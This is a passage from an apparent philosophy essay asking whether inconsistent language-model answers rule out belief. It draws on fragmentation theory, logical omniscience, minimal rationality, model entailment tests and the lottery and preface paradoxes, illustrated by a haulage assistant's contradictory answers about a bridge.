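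Schwitzgebel advises asking, in mixed cases, whether the ascription is good enough for the purpose at hand. If the dispatcher only wants to guess how the assistant will answer the next wording of the question, "it thinks the bridge is safe" will give him the right guess four times out of five. Someone deciding whether to let the assistant route lorries unsupervised also needs to know that it answers differently one time in five.

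Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum object that dispositionalism describes behaviour without explaining it. They cite an old card-sorting experiment. People told to pile up the spades and clubs were much faster and made fewer mistakes than people told to pile up the cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts, although the two piles contain the same cards. A natural explanation is that the second group's belief about the task contained two negations, which took time to work through. A dispositionalist can report that the second belief comes with a disposition to be slow, but it's hard to see how she could explain the slowness.

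Schwitzgebel argues that we care what people believe because we care what they will do, feel and infer, though he doesn't object to studying the machinery behind beliefs. On his view, an alien who recoiled from dungarees as we do would find them hideous whatever was inside its head. He also thinks that dispositions can explain events, as when we say that a glass broke because it was fragile. The card experiment is good evidence that human beliefs depend on structured representations, but weaker evidence that every believer must have them, which is the claim that matters for language models.

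### Beliefs as stored representations

Representationalists, who identify beliefs with internal representations, often use the image of a "belief box", which Jerry Fodor did much to develop. A representation that the bridge is open counts as a belief when it is in the belief box and as a desire when it is in the desire box. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum point out that the image was meant only to distinguish believing from other attitudes. It doesn't imply that all of a person's beliefs are stored together, or that anything checks them against each other. A person could store "the bridge is safe" and "the bridge is unsafe" separately and never notice the contradiction.

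People seem to hold on to contradictory information. Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021), in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, describe an experiment in which people read thirteen messages about a warehouse fire. The fifth message said that cans of oil paint and gas cylinders had been in the room where the fire began, and the sixth retracted this. Ten minutes later, 90% of the readers who had seen the retraction still mentioned the paint or the gas in their answers about the fire, for instance by blaming the toxic fumes on burning paint. Over 90% of the same readers also recalled the retraction. Bendaña and Mandelbaum conclude that these readers believed both the original message and its retraction.

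That conclusion may be too quick. One question asked for a "possible cause" of the fumes, and a reader who accepted the correction might still have offered paint as the only candidate available. Another of their examples avoids this problem. People who read that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots later rated the statement as more likely to be true, even if they had the information to refute it in memory and could correctly name the kilt when asked what the skirt is called.

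If beliefs are stored representations, inconsistent answers are only indirect evidence against belief. An interpretationist holds that being hopelessly incoherent is the same as lacking beliefs, but a representationalist treats incoherence as a symptom with several possible causes. When the assistant denies that the lorry can cross "without danger", it may have stored nothing about the bridge's strength and be guessing. It may have stored that the bridge is strong enough but failed to retrieve this under the new wording. Or it may have stored two contradictory claims, perhaps one from the inspection report and one from many news stories about old bridges, and the word "danger" brought up the second. The assistant lacks a belief on the matter only if the first explanation is right. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum draw the same distinction for a person who slowly forgets a name. Further testing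 could settle whether the memory is gone or has only become hard to retrieve.

Inconsistency can still be strong evidence against belief. If an assistant's answers varied at random however the dispatcher asked, the simplest explanation would be that it had stored nothing. Contradictions also matter more when they occur close together. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that people feel discomfort when they meet evidence against something they believe, and change some belief to relieve it. On their view, such regularities determine which inner states are beliefs. So if the assistant kept relying on both "the bridge is safe" and "the bridge is unsafe" at once, with no sign of revising either, this would suggest that neither state functions as a belief. Claude's manganese reply is an awkward case because it reached the right answer but never withdrew the wrong one.

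Representationalism can also be stricter than its rivals, since it denies beliefs to a perfectly consistent system that lacks the right representations. And it has trouble with beliefs that nobody could plausibly have stored. For example, someone who knows that there are eight planets seems also to believe that there are fewer than 127. *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (2023) lists this among the main difficulties for the view. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that such a person infers the second claim when it comes up, and that the inference should take measurably longer than recalling the first.

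### One believer with several maps

In "Logic for Equivocators" (1982), David Lewis admitted that he had once held inconsistent beliefs about Princeton. He had believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant within 20 degrees, so the three beliefs could not all be true.

Egan, in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, describes how someone with these beliefs might behave. When a passer-by on Nassau Street asks this person which way is north, he points across the street. On the train, he points along the track. Wherever he is, he says the street and the railway run parallel, and he walks at right angles to one to reach the other.

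Egan thinks that Lewis uses two pictures of Princeton. He behaves in the street as if both lines ran east–west, and on the train as if both ran north–south. Each picture is possible, and he is inconsistent only because he uses both. Egan thinks that putting the three beliefs on one inconsistent list would misdescribe him, because he doesn't behave as if Princeton had an impossible geometry, and it's hard to imagine what that would look like. Philosophers have long described belief as a map by which we steer. Egan borrows from Seth Yalcin the suggestion that it is more like an atlas, from which we take different maps on different occasions. Both of Lewis's maps show the lines as parallel, so he relies on that belief everywhere.

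A believer is fragmented when its beliefs are divided into separate bodies, each coherent and each active in different situations. Fragmentation can describe contradictions and also failures to use what one knows. A friend of Egan's was watching a film when a storm cut the power, and went upstairs to check email on a computer that ran off the same supply, despite knowing that computers need electricity.

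Two fragments can even be active at once. Egan adapts an example from Robert Stalnaker, who with Lewis first proposed fragmentation. In it, Ron plays excellent chess while sincerely giving terrible advice to people at the next board, so one body of beliefs must be guiding his moves and another his advice. An assistant would resemble Ron if it warned against using the bridge and sent a lorry over it in the same message.

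Fragmentationists require coherence only within each fragment, and an agent whose fragments disagree may be managing its beliefs well. Egan argues that a believer who acquires some of its beliefs in unreliable ways may benefit from keeping them separate from the rest. For example, the assistant might sensibly prevent a driver's unconfirmed message about the bridge from affecting what it had learned from the inspection report.

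### A table of what is available when

*Fragmentation and information access* (Elga and Rayo, 2019) describes fragmented believers with access tables. Each row pairs a choice situation, such as being asked a certain kind of question, with the information the person can use immediately in that situation. When asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, a character called Jack immediately replies that she is his neighbour in apartment 23-H, but he can't remember her name when asked who lives there. Jack's table therefore includes this information in the row for the first kind of question but not in the row for the second. To predict what a person will do, one finds the row for their situation and works out which action would satisfy their desires if the information in that row were true.

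A table for the haulage firm's assistant might use types of prompt as its situations.

| Task set by the prompt | Information the assistant can use |
|---|---|
| Say whether the lorry can cross "safely" | The bridge is strong enough for the lorry |
| Answer a question that mentions danger or risk | The bridge is too weak for the lorry |
| Plan the lorry's route | The bridge is strong enough for the lorry |

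This is more informative than saying that the assistant contradicts itself. An assistant that called the bridge strong whenever someone mentioned danger, but planned every route to avoid the bridge, would also contradict itself, and the dispatcher would have to handle it differently. Elga and Rayo give the example of two witnesses to a crime. The first confidently picks bearded men out of line-ups but helps a police artist draw a beardless face, and the second does the reverse. Both are confused about the beard, but we can predict what each will do only with a table of which task brings out which face.

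A table doesn't specify the mechanism behind it. Elga and Rayo want to be able to say that two aliens with entirely different minds have the same information available for the same task, and the same goes for a person and a language model.

Elga and Rayo would ascribe an ordinary belief only if the table as a whole predicts enough of the dispositions that go with it, and they rely on Schwitzgebel's account of those dispositions. They reject the simpler rule that the assistant believes whatever appears in any row, because it would then believe both that the bridge is strong enough and that it is too weak. The assistant's table predicts that lorries will go over the bridge, and that the assistant will answer yes to one question and give a warning in reply to another. The best answer to whether it believes that the bridge is safe may therefore still be "sort of". Fragmentation lets us describe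 an inconsistent model exactly, but that description may not include the plain belief that the dispatcher was asking about.

### Do fragments come too cheaply?

Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, argues that fragments explain nothing. His example is Magellan, a man whose beliefs about two streets are inconsistent, as Lewis's were about Princeton. A fragmentationist might propose the law that if Magellan believes something, he will act as if it is true whenever the fragment containing it is active. But Norby can find no account of what makes a fragment active except that the person is disposed to act as if its contents were true. On that definition, the law amounts only to the claim that Magellan is disposed to act as if something is true when he is disposed to act as if it is true.

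A fragmentationist could make the weaker claim that people act on each of their beliefs in some circumstances. Norby replies that people also sometimes act on things they don't believe. If a woman says that the man with the gold tooth stole her hat, a listener who knows that the tooth isn't gold may talk as if it were. Language models often do this too. If the dispatcher told the assistant to assume for an exercise that the bridge had collapsed, the assistant would plan accordingly, apparently without believing that it had.

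If the coin-tossing machine is asked twenty yes-or-no questions about whether the bridge is safe, two fragments are enough to fit any of the 2²⁰ possible sets of answers, a little over a million. The first fragment covers every question that got a yes, and the second covers every question that got a no. Each fragment is consistent, even though the machine believes nothing.

Limiting the number of fragments therefore isn't enough, because the interpreter can still draw the boundary between them after seeing the answers. If the interpreter must say in advance that questions mentioning danger belong to one fragment and all others to another, only four sets of answers will fit, since the answers within each fragment must be all yes or all no. The coin-tosser has about a 1 in 260,000 chance of producing one of them.

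Fragmentationists accept that they need constraints of this kind. Egan says that there should be something a subject could do that would make it wrong to interpret it as having beliefs, and that finding suitable constraints is urgent. Elga and Rayo require the rows of a table to be fine enough to capture as many of the subject's rational dispositions as possible, yet coarse enough to give a reasonably systematic description. A table with a separate row for every wording would not be systematic enough.

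Bendaña and Mandelbaum go further and look for fragments in how minds store information. On their view, a fragment is a separate data structure, and the surroundings in which someone learns something influence which fragment stores it. They point to conditioning experiments. If a dog learns in one room to expect food when a bell rings, then unlearns this in a second room, it salivates at the bell again when it returns to the first. They suggest that the first room reactivates the fragment the dog formed there, which the unlearning in the second room did not change.

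*Implicit Bias and the Fragmented Mind* presents the two approaches as a dilemma. If beliefs are dispositions, fragments only restate the behaviour they were supposed to explain. If beliefs are stored representations, the explanation lies in which of them the person can access, and fragments add nothing to it. Norby would agree with the second point. Memory researchers already study the cues that bring back particular memories, and he sees no need for fragments once we know those cues.

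The best reply is that fragmentation, unlike a list of cues, predicts that beliefs come and go in groups. When Lewis boarded the train, his opinion about the street should have changed along with his opinion about the track. Norby has evidence against this prediction. A picture of an octopus may bring back what someone knows about octopuses but not what they know about spiders, even though the same memory system holds both. If each belief has its own cues, beliefs need not change together. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between people and models.

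Some of the human evidence for fragments is as weak as Norby fears. In one experiment Bendaña and Mandelbaum describe, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter then showed them the rejected face as if it were their choice. Most didn't notice and went on to justify the choice they hadn't made. Bendaña and Mandelbaum explain results of this kind by saying people store both attitudes. But there was no evidence that the second attitude existed before the switch, and the participants may have made up reasons on the spot.

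Bendaña and Mandelbaum also cite a study in which people guessed quantities, such as the percentage of the world's airports that are in the United States, and later guessed again without warning. The average of the two guesses was closer to the truth than either guess alone, especially when the guesses were three weeks apart. They infer that the second guess drew on a different fragment. However, a person who drew both guesses at random from a single spread of credences would show the same improvement. Likewise, a language model whose estimates improve when several of its answers are averaged could be drawing them all from a single spread.

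### How a model could pass or fail

Suppose the dispatcher suspects that the assistant has two fragments about the bridge and that any mention of danger activates the second. He could write forty new prompts, half of which mention danger, and vary their length, politeness and layout. The prompts should also cover more than the original question, such as whether a school bus could use the bridge or whether the detour is worth the fuel. If he is right, the assistant will give one consistent set of answers across all these topics when a prompt mentions danger and another when it doesn't, and politeness and layout will make little difference.

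Another useful test is a prompt that falls under two rows of the table. "Plan a route that avoids unnecessary risk" is a request for a route that also mentions risk, so the dispatcher needs a rule, set in advance, for which row to use.

If the answers vary as much within each group as between the groups, the assistant fails. The dispatcher could save the theory by adding a row for every surprising prompt, but he would end up with a list of the assistant's past answers, and he could make an equally good list for the coin-tosser. He should also check whether two fragments predict better than one. In the experiments by Smolin and Wilder, one number per case predicted most of the strongest models' responses, and where that happens, fragments can add little to the predictions.

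To answer Norby's point about playing along, the dispatcher needs to show that the assistant's states respond to evidence. He could give it a new inspection report that finds a serious crack. Egan expects new evidence to change some fragments and not others, so the assistant needn't change every answer. But at least one of the two groups of answers should change and stay changed. If neither group changes, whatever the report says, the assistant is more like someone following an instruction than someone who believes the bridge is strong or weak.

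The last test is to bring the fragments together. Rayo and Elga, in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, hold that rationality often requires thinking that makes a mind more unified, though it doesn't require anyone to see every logical consequence of their beliefs. The dispatcher can show the assistant both of its answers, let it reason at length, and ask which is right. Someone in Lewis's situation would look at a map, drop one of the three beliefs and point the right way from then on. If the assistant checks its two answers against the report, settles on one and keeps to it for the rest of the conversation, it has behaved as Lewis would. If it agrees that the answers conflict but gives both again a few messages later, the claim that it has two coherent bodies of belief about the bridge becomes hard to defend.

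## How much logic a believer must follow

Interpretationists and fragmentationists both require some coherence of a believer, but this requirement means little without specifying how much logic the believer must follow. The simplest proposal is closure, which requires a believer to believe everything that follows logically from its beliefs. Closure is far too strong, but the best-known formal theory of belief implies it.

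### Belief as truth in every open possibility

The theory comes from the logician Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), he treated an attitude such as belief as dividing the ways the world could be into those that fit the attitude and those that don't. Someone believes a claim if it is true in every possibility that fits their beliefs.

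Suppose an old bridge has a deck and piers, each of which is either sound or unsound, so there are four possibilities. The haulage firm's assistant accepts an inspection report that calls the deck sound and doesn't mention the piers. That leaves two possibilities, one with sound piers and one with unsound piers. The deck is sound in both, so the assistant believes the deck is sound, but it has no belief about whether the piers are.

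"The deck or the piers are sound" is also true in both possibilities, so the assistant believes that too. In general, if a believer believes A, then A is true in every open possibility. If B follows from A, then B is also true in all of those possibilities, so the believer believes B. A logical truth, such as "the piers are sound or they are not", is true in every possibility, so every believer believes all logical truths, however long and complicated. Philosophers call this result logical omniscience.

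Contradictions cause even more trouble. If the assistant believed both that the deck was sound and that it wasn't, its beliefs would leave no possibility open. Every claim would then be true in all the open possibilities, because there aren't any, so the assistant would believe everything. Some versions of the theory avoid this by assuming that at least one possibility always stays open, but then nobody can have contradictory beliefs.

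Parikh (2007), in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience*, describes an absurd consequence of Hintikka's theory. The Peano axioms are a short list of basic principles about whole numbers, such as that every number has a next one. On Hintikka's theory, as soon as a student learns these axioms, she knows every theorem that follows from them, including those that nobody has proved.

No computer program can be a perfect logician either. In *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science* (1988), the philosopher Christopher Cherniak points to Alonzo Church's proof that no algorithm can determine, for every set of premises and every conclusion in standard logic, whether the conclusion follows.

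An algorithm can do the simpler task of checking whether claims joined by "and", "or" and "not" could all be true together. It can use a truth table, which lists every combination of true and false, but each extra independent claim doubles the table's length. Cherniak imagined a computer that checks one line in the time light takes to cross a proton, about 3 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds. In 20 billion years, the age he assumed for the universe, it would check about 2 × 10⁴¹ lines, too few to finish a table for 138 independent claims, which has about 3.5 × 10⁴¹. With the current estimate of 13.8 billion years, it would fail at 137 claims.

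These figures apply only to truth tables. Cleverer methods are much faster on many sets of claims, although none is known to be fast on all of them. But 138 claims is far fewer than the roughly three million items that Cherniak guessed an adult mind contains.

Neither closure nor perfect consistency can therefore be the standard in step 1 of the argument from inconsistency, since nobody meets either of them.

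### Repairing the theory

Hintikka first responded by treating the theory as an ideal. He conceded that people miss consequences of what they know, but held that someone who keeps denying such a consequence is in an indefensible position, because an argument they would accept could show them their mistake. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, replies that there may be no such argument. The sentences could be too long for anyone to read, or the person might reject one of the rules of logic involved. If "indefensible" means only that a proof exists, Hintikka has just repeated that the conclusion follows. In any case, we can use an ideal that everyone falls short of to rank believers, but not to distinguish a poor believer from something with no beliefs.

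Other logicians separate implicit from explicit belief. The student implicitly believes everything that is true in all her open possibilities, but explicitly believes only the claims she is also aware of. This explains why she can't recite theorems she has never thought about. It is less helpful when she wonders whether a particular theorem is true, because she is then aware of the theorem but doesn't believe it. "Awareness" therefore has to mean something closer to having worked the theorem out. The distinction also helps little when a believer contradicts itself. The assistant's contradictory beliefs leave no possibilities open, so it would implicitly believe everything and explicitly believe every claim it was aware of.

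In the 1970s, Hintikka proposed a different repair, in which the open possibilities can include some that only look possible. For example, a student who hasn't seen Euclid's proof may leave open a situation in which the axioms hold and there is a largest prime number. No such situation could exist, but because she hasn't ruled it out, she doesn't yet believe that there are infinitely many primes.

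If any impossible situation may count as open, we can find a set of them that matches the coin-tossing machine's answers, just as we could with fragments. Hintikka therefore allowed only impossible situations whose contradictions are too subtle for the believer to notice. Jago explains that Hintikka measured subtlety by the number of objects one has to consider in turn to spell out a claim. "Every bridge has a weakest pier" requires a bridge, then one of its piers, then another pier to compare it with. Someone can understand this claim and still miss a contradiction that appears only when one considers more objects than that.

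Robert Stalnaker refused to admit impossible situations. He took the content of a belief to be just a set of possibilities, so all truths of arithmetic have the same content, since each is true in every possibility. The student already believes that content. On his view, she doesn't know that the sentence "there are infinitely many primes" expresses it, so her ignorance is about language. Critics reply that she knows what each word means and how the words combine, and that these facts entail that the sentence is true, so by closure she should know that it is true. Stalnaker can answer that she hasn't brought this knowledge together because it belongs to different fragments. That may be right, but it brings back the original question of how much a believer has to bring together.

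One could also require closure only under easy inferences. Anyone who believes that the bridge is open and strong surely believes that it is open. It seems almost as clear that someone who believes one claim, and believes that it implies another, believes the other. (Whether believing several claims separately requires believing their conjunction is more controversial, because of the lottery and preface paradoxes.) But a long proof is a chain of easy steps, so a believer that must take every easy step from whatever it believes must also believe the theorem. If the easy rules are enough to carry out such proofs, the restricted condition is as demanding as full closure. A workable standard therefore has to allow believers to miss some easy inferences.

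### Minimal rationality

Cherniak (1983), in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, proposed that a minimally rational believer can draw some but not all of the sound inferences that would help it choose what to do, and can remove some but not all of the inconsistencies among its beliefs.

In one of Cherniak's examples, a man called Smith checks whether a petrol tank is empty by looking inside with a lit match. Smith believes that flames ignite petrol and that his match has a flame, and he doesn't want to die. Nobody concludes from the accident that Smith lacked one of these beliefs. Cherniak argues that people can combine only the beliefs in their short-term memory, which holds about six items, and file the rest by topic. Smith had filed the fact about flames under ways of lighting fires and the match under ways of seeing in the dark.

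Cherniak requires a believer to draw some but not all correct conclusions, and he also appeals to a theory of how memory is organised and which inferences are difficult. The theory predicts that a believer will miss hard inferences more often than easy ones and have more trouble combining facts it learned in unrelated settings. The requirement alone may seem too weak, since a coin-tossing machine also draws a few correct conclusions by luck, but the machine's failures don't follow this pattern.

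Language models can be judged in the same way, except that their limits are different. A model's context acts somewhat like a short-term memory but can hold far more than six items. If the inspection report in the context says that the bridge can carry ten tonnes, limited memory doesn't excuse the assistant for denying that it can carry eight. Facts that a model learned from separate documents in training are more like Smith's beliefs about fire and light. The dispatcher can find out which problem he has by putting both facts in the prompt. If the assistant then draws the conclusion, it probably had both beliefs but hadn't connected them. If it still denies the conclusion, it is harder to argue that it understood the facts.

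### Missed consequences, contradictions and paraphrases

Closure gives every lapse from logic the same verdict. On a weaker standard, it matters what sort of lapse it is.

Missing a consequence is the least serious logical failure, and it matters less the harder the inference is. An assistant that hasn't worked out the combined weight of a convoy can still believe what each lorry weighs. Failing to believe something also differs from believing its opposite. Yes-or-no tests hide this difference, because a model that hasn't drawn the conclusion may answer no and so appear to contradict itself. A fairer test would also allow the answer "I haven't worked that out".

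Recognizing a direct contradiction requires no inference, so a believer can't be excused on the grounds that the reasoning was difficult. Such a contradiction counts most when the two statements come close together. Cherniak similarly argues that the size of a set of beliefs matters. It would be irrational to assert a single claim and add that it is false, but quite reasonable to suspect that one of your millions of beliefs is false.

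Failing to recognise a paraphrase is harder to weigh, because its seriousness depends on what beliefs are. If a belief is about the bridge, it should produce the same answer whether the question is about a ten-tonne lorry or a lorry weighing 10,000 kilograms. On Stalnaker's approach, someone who misses the equivalence may be ignorant only about words, as a visitor with little English might be. A model that writes fluently can't easily be excused this way when the wording is plain. More likely, its answer depends on the words of the question, and then nothing it has stored would guide its choices when the same situation was described differently. Reversing an answer under an easy paraphrase should therefore count more against attributing the belief than missing a consequence of similar difficulty. Logically equivalent sentences aren't always paraphrases, though, because all logical truths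 are equivalent, including ones that nobody would recognise as logical truths.

### Entailment as a test for language models

Machine-learning researchers have mostly tested the simplest sort of inference. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) treats logically coherent belief as a trait that a model shows to some degree in its behaviour. It builds on an entailment test from *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021). Each item has a general statement ("Birds have wings"), a linking statement ("A blackbird is a bird") and a specific one ("Blackbirds have wings"). Ward and colleagues discarded 593 of the 1,289 items as mislabelled or unclear, then asked 14 OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral models about each remaining statement separately. When a model accepted the general and linking statements, they counted it as coherent if it also accepted the specific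 one.

The scores ran from 72.6% for Claude 2.0 to 88.6% for Claude Instant 1.2, with GPT-4 at 84.7%. These models are now history, but the weaknesses of the measure apply to newer models too. A machine that said yes to everything would score 100%. (Ward and colleagues also checked whether models that denied the specific statement went on to deny the general one, and such a machine would never produce a case for that check.)

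A model could also score well by remembering facts one at a time. Suppose it gets 90% of the statements right without connecting any of them, and half of the general statements are true. Of the general statements it accepts, 90% will be true, and it will accept 90% of the specific statements that go with those. The other 10% will be false, and it will wrongly accept 10% of the matching specific statements. Its coherence score will be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. GPT-4 answered 89.9% of the questions correctly, and its coherence score was less than three points above 82%. On a broader measure, which counted every pair where its answers to the general and specific statements agreed, GPT-4 reached 89.5%, while the model that only remembers facts would again get 82%. This suggests some connection between GPT-4's answers, although errors that affect a whole topic could have the same effect.

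Ward and colleagues warn that question-answering gives a narrow view of belief. A stricter test would use invented facts, which a model can't have memorised, and change one to see whether the answers that depend on it also change.

Two papers by Gregor Betz and Kyle Richardson, published in 2022 and 2023, study where the contradictions come from. Their project's summary, DebateLab@KIT's *Can Large Language Models Rationally Revise Their Beliefs?*, compares a newly trained model to a committee. For example, three writers might agree that a bridge is safe only if its deck and piers are both sound, and each might be consistent, but they disagree about the facts.

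| Writer | Is the deck sound? | Are the piers sound? | Is the bridge safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A model that adopted the majority view on each question could contradict itself even if none of its sources did. Theorists of group decisions call this a discursive dilemma. Betz and Richardson's experiments supported the idea that models acquire inconsistent judgments this way.

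They then tried to repair the models by training them towards closure. They had a model write down its beliefs and what followed from them, then trained it on that text. This removed many but not all of the inconsistencies. When they repeated the work with credences, a newly learned belief spread properly to the model's other beliefs only after this self-training.

These results fit Cherniak's standard fairly well, since the models could remove some inconsistencies with extra training, though researchers had to arrange that training. A deployed model's weights are fixed, so it has to correct itself by reasoning in context, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did when it almost never contradicted itself on Arcuschin and colleagues' reversed comparisons.

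## The lottery and preface paradoxes

Someone who believes that a bridge is open and that it is strong seems committed to believing that it is both. The general rule, called closure under conjunction, is that anyone who rationally believes each of several claims can rationally believe that all of them are true. Two paradoxes from the 1960s cast doubt on this rule. If the rule fails, a perfectly rational believer can hold outright beliefs that cannot all be true, and critics of attributing beliefs to language models can't treat every inconsistency as a defect.

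### A thousand tickets and a book

The philosopher Henry Kyburg came up with the lottery paradox in 1961. Suppose a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one will win, so each ticket has a 0.999 chance of losing. These claims all look right:

1. It is rational to believe a claim that is probable enough, and 0.999 is enough.
2. If it is rational to believe each of several claims, it is rational to believe that they are all true.
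3. It is never rational to believe an obvious contradiction.

Since 0.999 is enough, it is rational to believe that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on up to ticket 1,000. Closure under conjunction then makes it rational to believe that every ticket will lose. But it is also rational to believe that one ticket will win, because the rules guarantee a winner. By closure again, it is rational to believe the contradiction that every ticket will lose and one will win. Raising the threshold doesn't help, as Kyburg explains in *Probabilistic Acceptance* (2013), because for any threshold short of certainty, a large enough lottery causes the same problem.

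Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, found a similar conflict in something that authors do all the time.

1. An author rationally believes each claim in her new book.
2. She rationally believes that at least one claim in it is false, because readers have found mistakes in her earlier books.
3. It is not rational to hold beliefs that one knows cannot all be true.

The preface paradox doesn't depend on a rule about probability, since the author is only learning from experience. Makinson tentatively concluded that each of her beliefs is rational but the whole collection is not. He admitted the unwelcome implication that she must change her beliefs to make the collection rational, even though nothing is wrong with any one of them.

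### What the Lockean thesis implies

According to the Lockean thesis, named after John Locke, it is rational to believe a claim outright if and only if one's credence in it reaches a certain threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.95 and the author has a credence of 0.99 in each of her book's 500 independent claims.

She believes every claim, because 0.99 is above the threshold. The probability that all 500 are true is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007, so her credence that at least one is false is about 0.993, and she believes that too. She now has 501 beliefs that cannot all be true, although her credences obey the rules of probability. Closure under conjunction fails with as few as six claims. The probability that five of her claims are all true is 0.951, but for six it is 0.941, so she believes the conjunction of any five but not of any six.

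These figures depend on the claims being independent. If she had copied all 500 from one source that was either entirely right or entirely wrong, she could have a credence of 0.99 in the whole book.

Conflicts of this kind also require a minimum number of claims. If *n* claims cannot all be true, at most *n* − 1 of them are true, so their probabilities add up to at most *n* − 1 and at least one of them has a probability of (*n* − 1)/*n* or less. That limit is ½ for two claims, ⅔ for three, and 0.95 for twenty. So a Lockean with a threshold of 0.95 can have inconsistent beliefs only if the inconsistency involves at least twenty of them. Kyburg proves an equivalent result and distinguishes weak inconsistency, where a set of statements cannot all be true, from strong inconsistency, where someone accepts a single self-contradictory statement. High probability can lead only to the weak kind.

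### Giving up closure under conjunction

Kyburg concludes that we should give up closure under conjunction and tolerate the inconsistency. His best example is scientific measurement. If measurement errors follow the usual bell curve, each reading has a 99.7% chance of being within three standard deviations of the true value, but a thousand readings have about a 93% chance of including at least one outside that range. Nobody can tell which reading to drop, so we can't follow the usual advice to find the false belief and drop it, and throwing all the readings away would be absurd.

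Kyburg still lets a believer draw conclusions from several beliefs at once, but the guaranteed probability of those conclusions falls as more beliefs are combined. If each of *k* claims has a probability of at least 1 − ε, their conjunction has a probability of at least 1 − *k*ε, and so does anything that follows from it. Two claims with probabilities of at least 0.99 therefore support a conclusion with a probability of at least 0.98. He ties acceptance to stakes, so someone might act on either claim alone at stakes of 100 to 1, but on both together only at stakes of up to 50 to 1.

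Richard Foley, who developed the modern Lockean thesis, also gives up the closure rule. So does David Christensen, who thinks that logic constrains belief mainly through the rules for credences. Makinson later moved in this direction. In *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (2012), he accepts that inconsistent beliefs can be rational and looks for criteria for when to keep them.

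The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* raises a good objection to tolerating inconsistency. A paradox is a set of plausible claims that can't all be true, which puts pressure on us to reject one of them. If inconsistency is tolerable, we could simply believe all three claims about the lottery. The reply is that the pressure depends on the size of the set. When three claims can't all be true, at least one has a probability of ⅔ or less, but the author's 501 claims can all have probabilities above 0.99.

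The encyclopedia also describes a logic student who has to pick out 100 truths from a list containing only logical truths and contradictions. She believes each of her answers but, being modest, also believes that at least one is wrong. If any answer is wrong, that answer is a contradiction she believes. If none is, her belief that at least one is wrong denies a logical truth, so that belief is a contradiction. A sensible person can therefore believe a contradiction she can't recognise, as we should expect once we stop assuming logical omniscience. The example does not excuse believing a contradiction that is easy to see.

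### Giving up the Lockean thesis

Many philosophers would say that nobody should believe that their ticket will lose, only that it very probably will. One reason is that people don't usually assert that a ticket has lost until they hear the result, even though the news doesn't make them certain either, since a newsreader might misread the winning number. This suggests that belief requires a kind of evidence that the odds alone don't provide, however favourable.

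That may solve the lottery paradox, but the author has ordinary evidence for each of her claims. *Limitations of Skeptical Default Reasoning* (2013) explains that the philosopher John Pollock therefore treated the two paradoxes differently. When one ticket loses, the others become more likely to win, so on his view the beliefs about tickets undermine one another and we should hold none of them. The claims in a book don't undermine one another in this way and could all be true, so the author should keep them and drop the belief that one is false. This keeps her consistent, but it requires her to believe 500 claims at 0.99 each while refusing to believe that at least one is false, which has a probability of 0.993 and is supported by her own experience.

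Another way to keep beliefs consistent is to accept a probable claim only if it fits with what one has already accepted. Kyburg objects that one's beliefs would then depend on the order in which one considered the claims. Suppose the haulage firm's assistant knows that frost will close exactly one of 1,000 similar bridges this winter. If it goes down the list this way, it will say that each of the first 999 will stay open and that the last one will close. A dispatcher would rather have an inconsistent assistant that says of every bridge that it will stay open, but also says that one of them will close.

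Defenders of the Lockean thesis also appeal to how people talk. Dorst, in *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy*, points out that it sounds wrong to say "The dog is probably outside, but I don't think she is." We also think that a person's lottery ticket will lose. Dorst accepts that ruling out the alternatives is an important attitude, but denies that it is belief. The disagreement is therefore partly about which attitude should be called belief.

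### Making belief depend on stability

Hannes Leitgeb tries to keep consistency, closure and a version of the Lockean thesis. On his stability theory, rational belief in a claim requires a stably high credence, roughly one that would stay above one half after learning anything compatible with the claim. In the lottery, "ticket 1 will lose" is not stable, because someone who learned that the winner was either ticket 1 or ticket 2 would have to lower their credence in it from 0.999 to 0.5.

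Whether a belief is stable depends on which possibilities the believer distinguishes. If the only question is whether ticket 1 will win, the believer doesn't consider the possibility that the winner is either ticket 1 or ticket 2, and it is rational to believe that ticket 1 will lose. That belief is not rational if the question is which of the 1,000 tickets will win. Leitgeb's believers are consistent within each context but may not be across contexts.

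The problem is easier to see with the book. Suppose the author considers all 500 claims at once and learns that either they are all true or the first one is false. Her credence in the first claim should drop from 0.99 to about 0.4, because it was already so unlikely that they were all true. The same goes for each of the others, so when she considers all 500 together, she believes none of the claims in her own book. *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025) tries to work out exactly when a Lockean's beliefs are closed under logic. Closure under conjunction is enough, because anything that follows from a single belief is at least as probable as that belief and so is also believed.

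### Aiming at accuracy

In *Dr. Truthlove*, Easwaran (2015) assumes that a believer cares only about believing truths and avoiding false beliefs. A true belief earns R points, a false one loses W points, and having no belief scores zero. Believing a claim with probability *p* has an expected score of R*p* − W(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above W/(R + W). Maximizing the expected score therefore yields the Lockean thesis, with a threshold set by the relative sizes of R and W. A threshold of 0.95 suits someone for whom a false belief is 19 times as bad as a true belief is good.

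Suppose a true belief earns R = 1 point, a false one loses W = 19, and five of the author's 500 claims are false, as she should expect. Her claims earn 495 − 95 = 400 points, and her belief that the book contains an error earns one more. She would score higher if she dropped only the five false claims, but she doesn't know which they are. If she believed nothing in order to be consistent, she would score zero.

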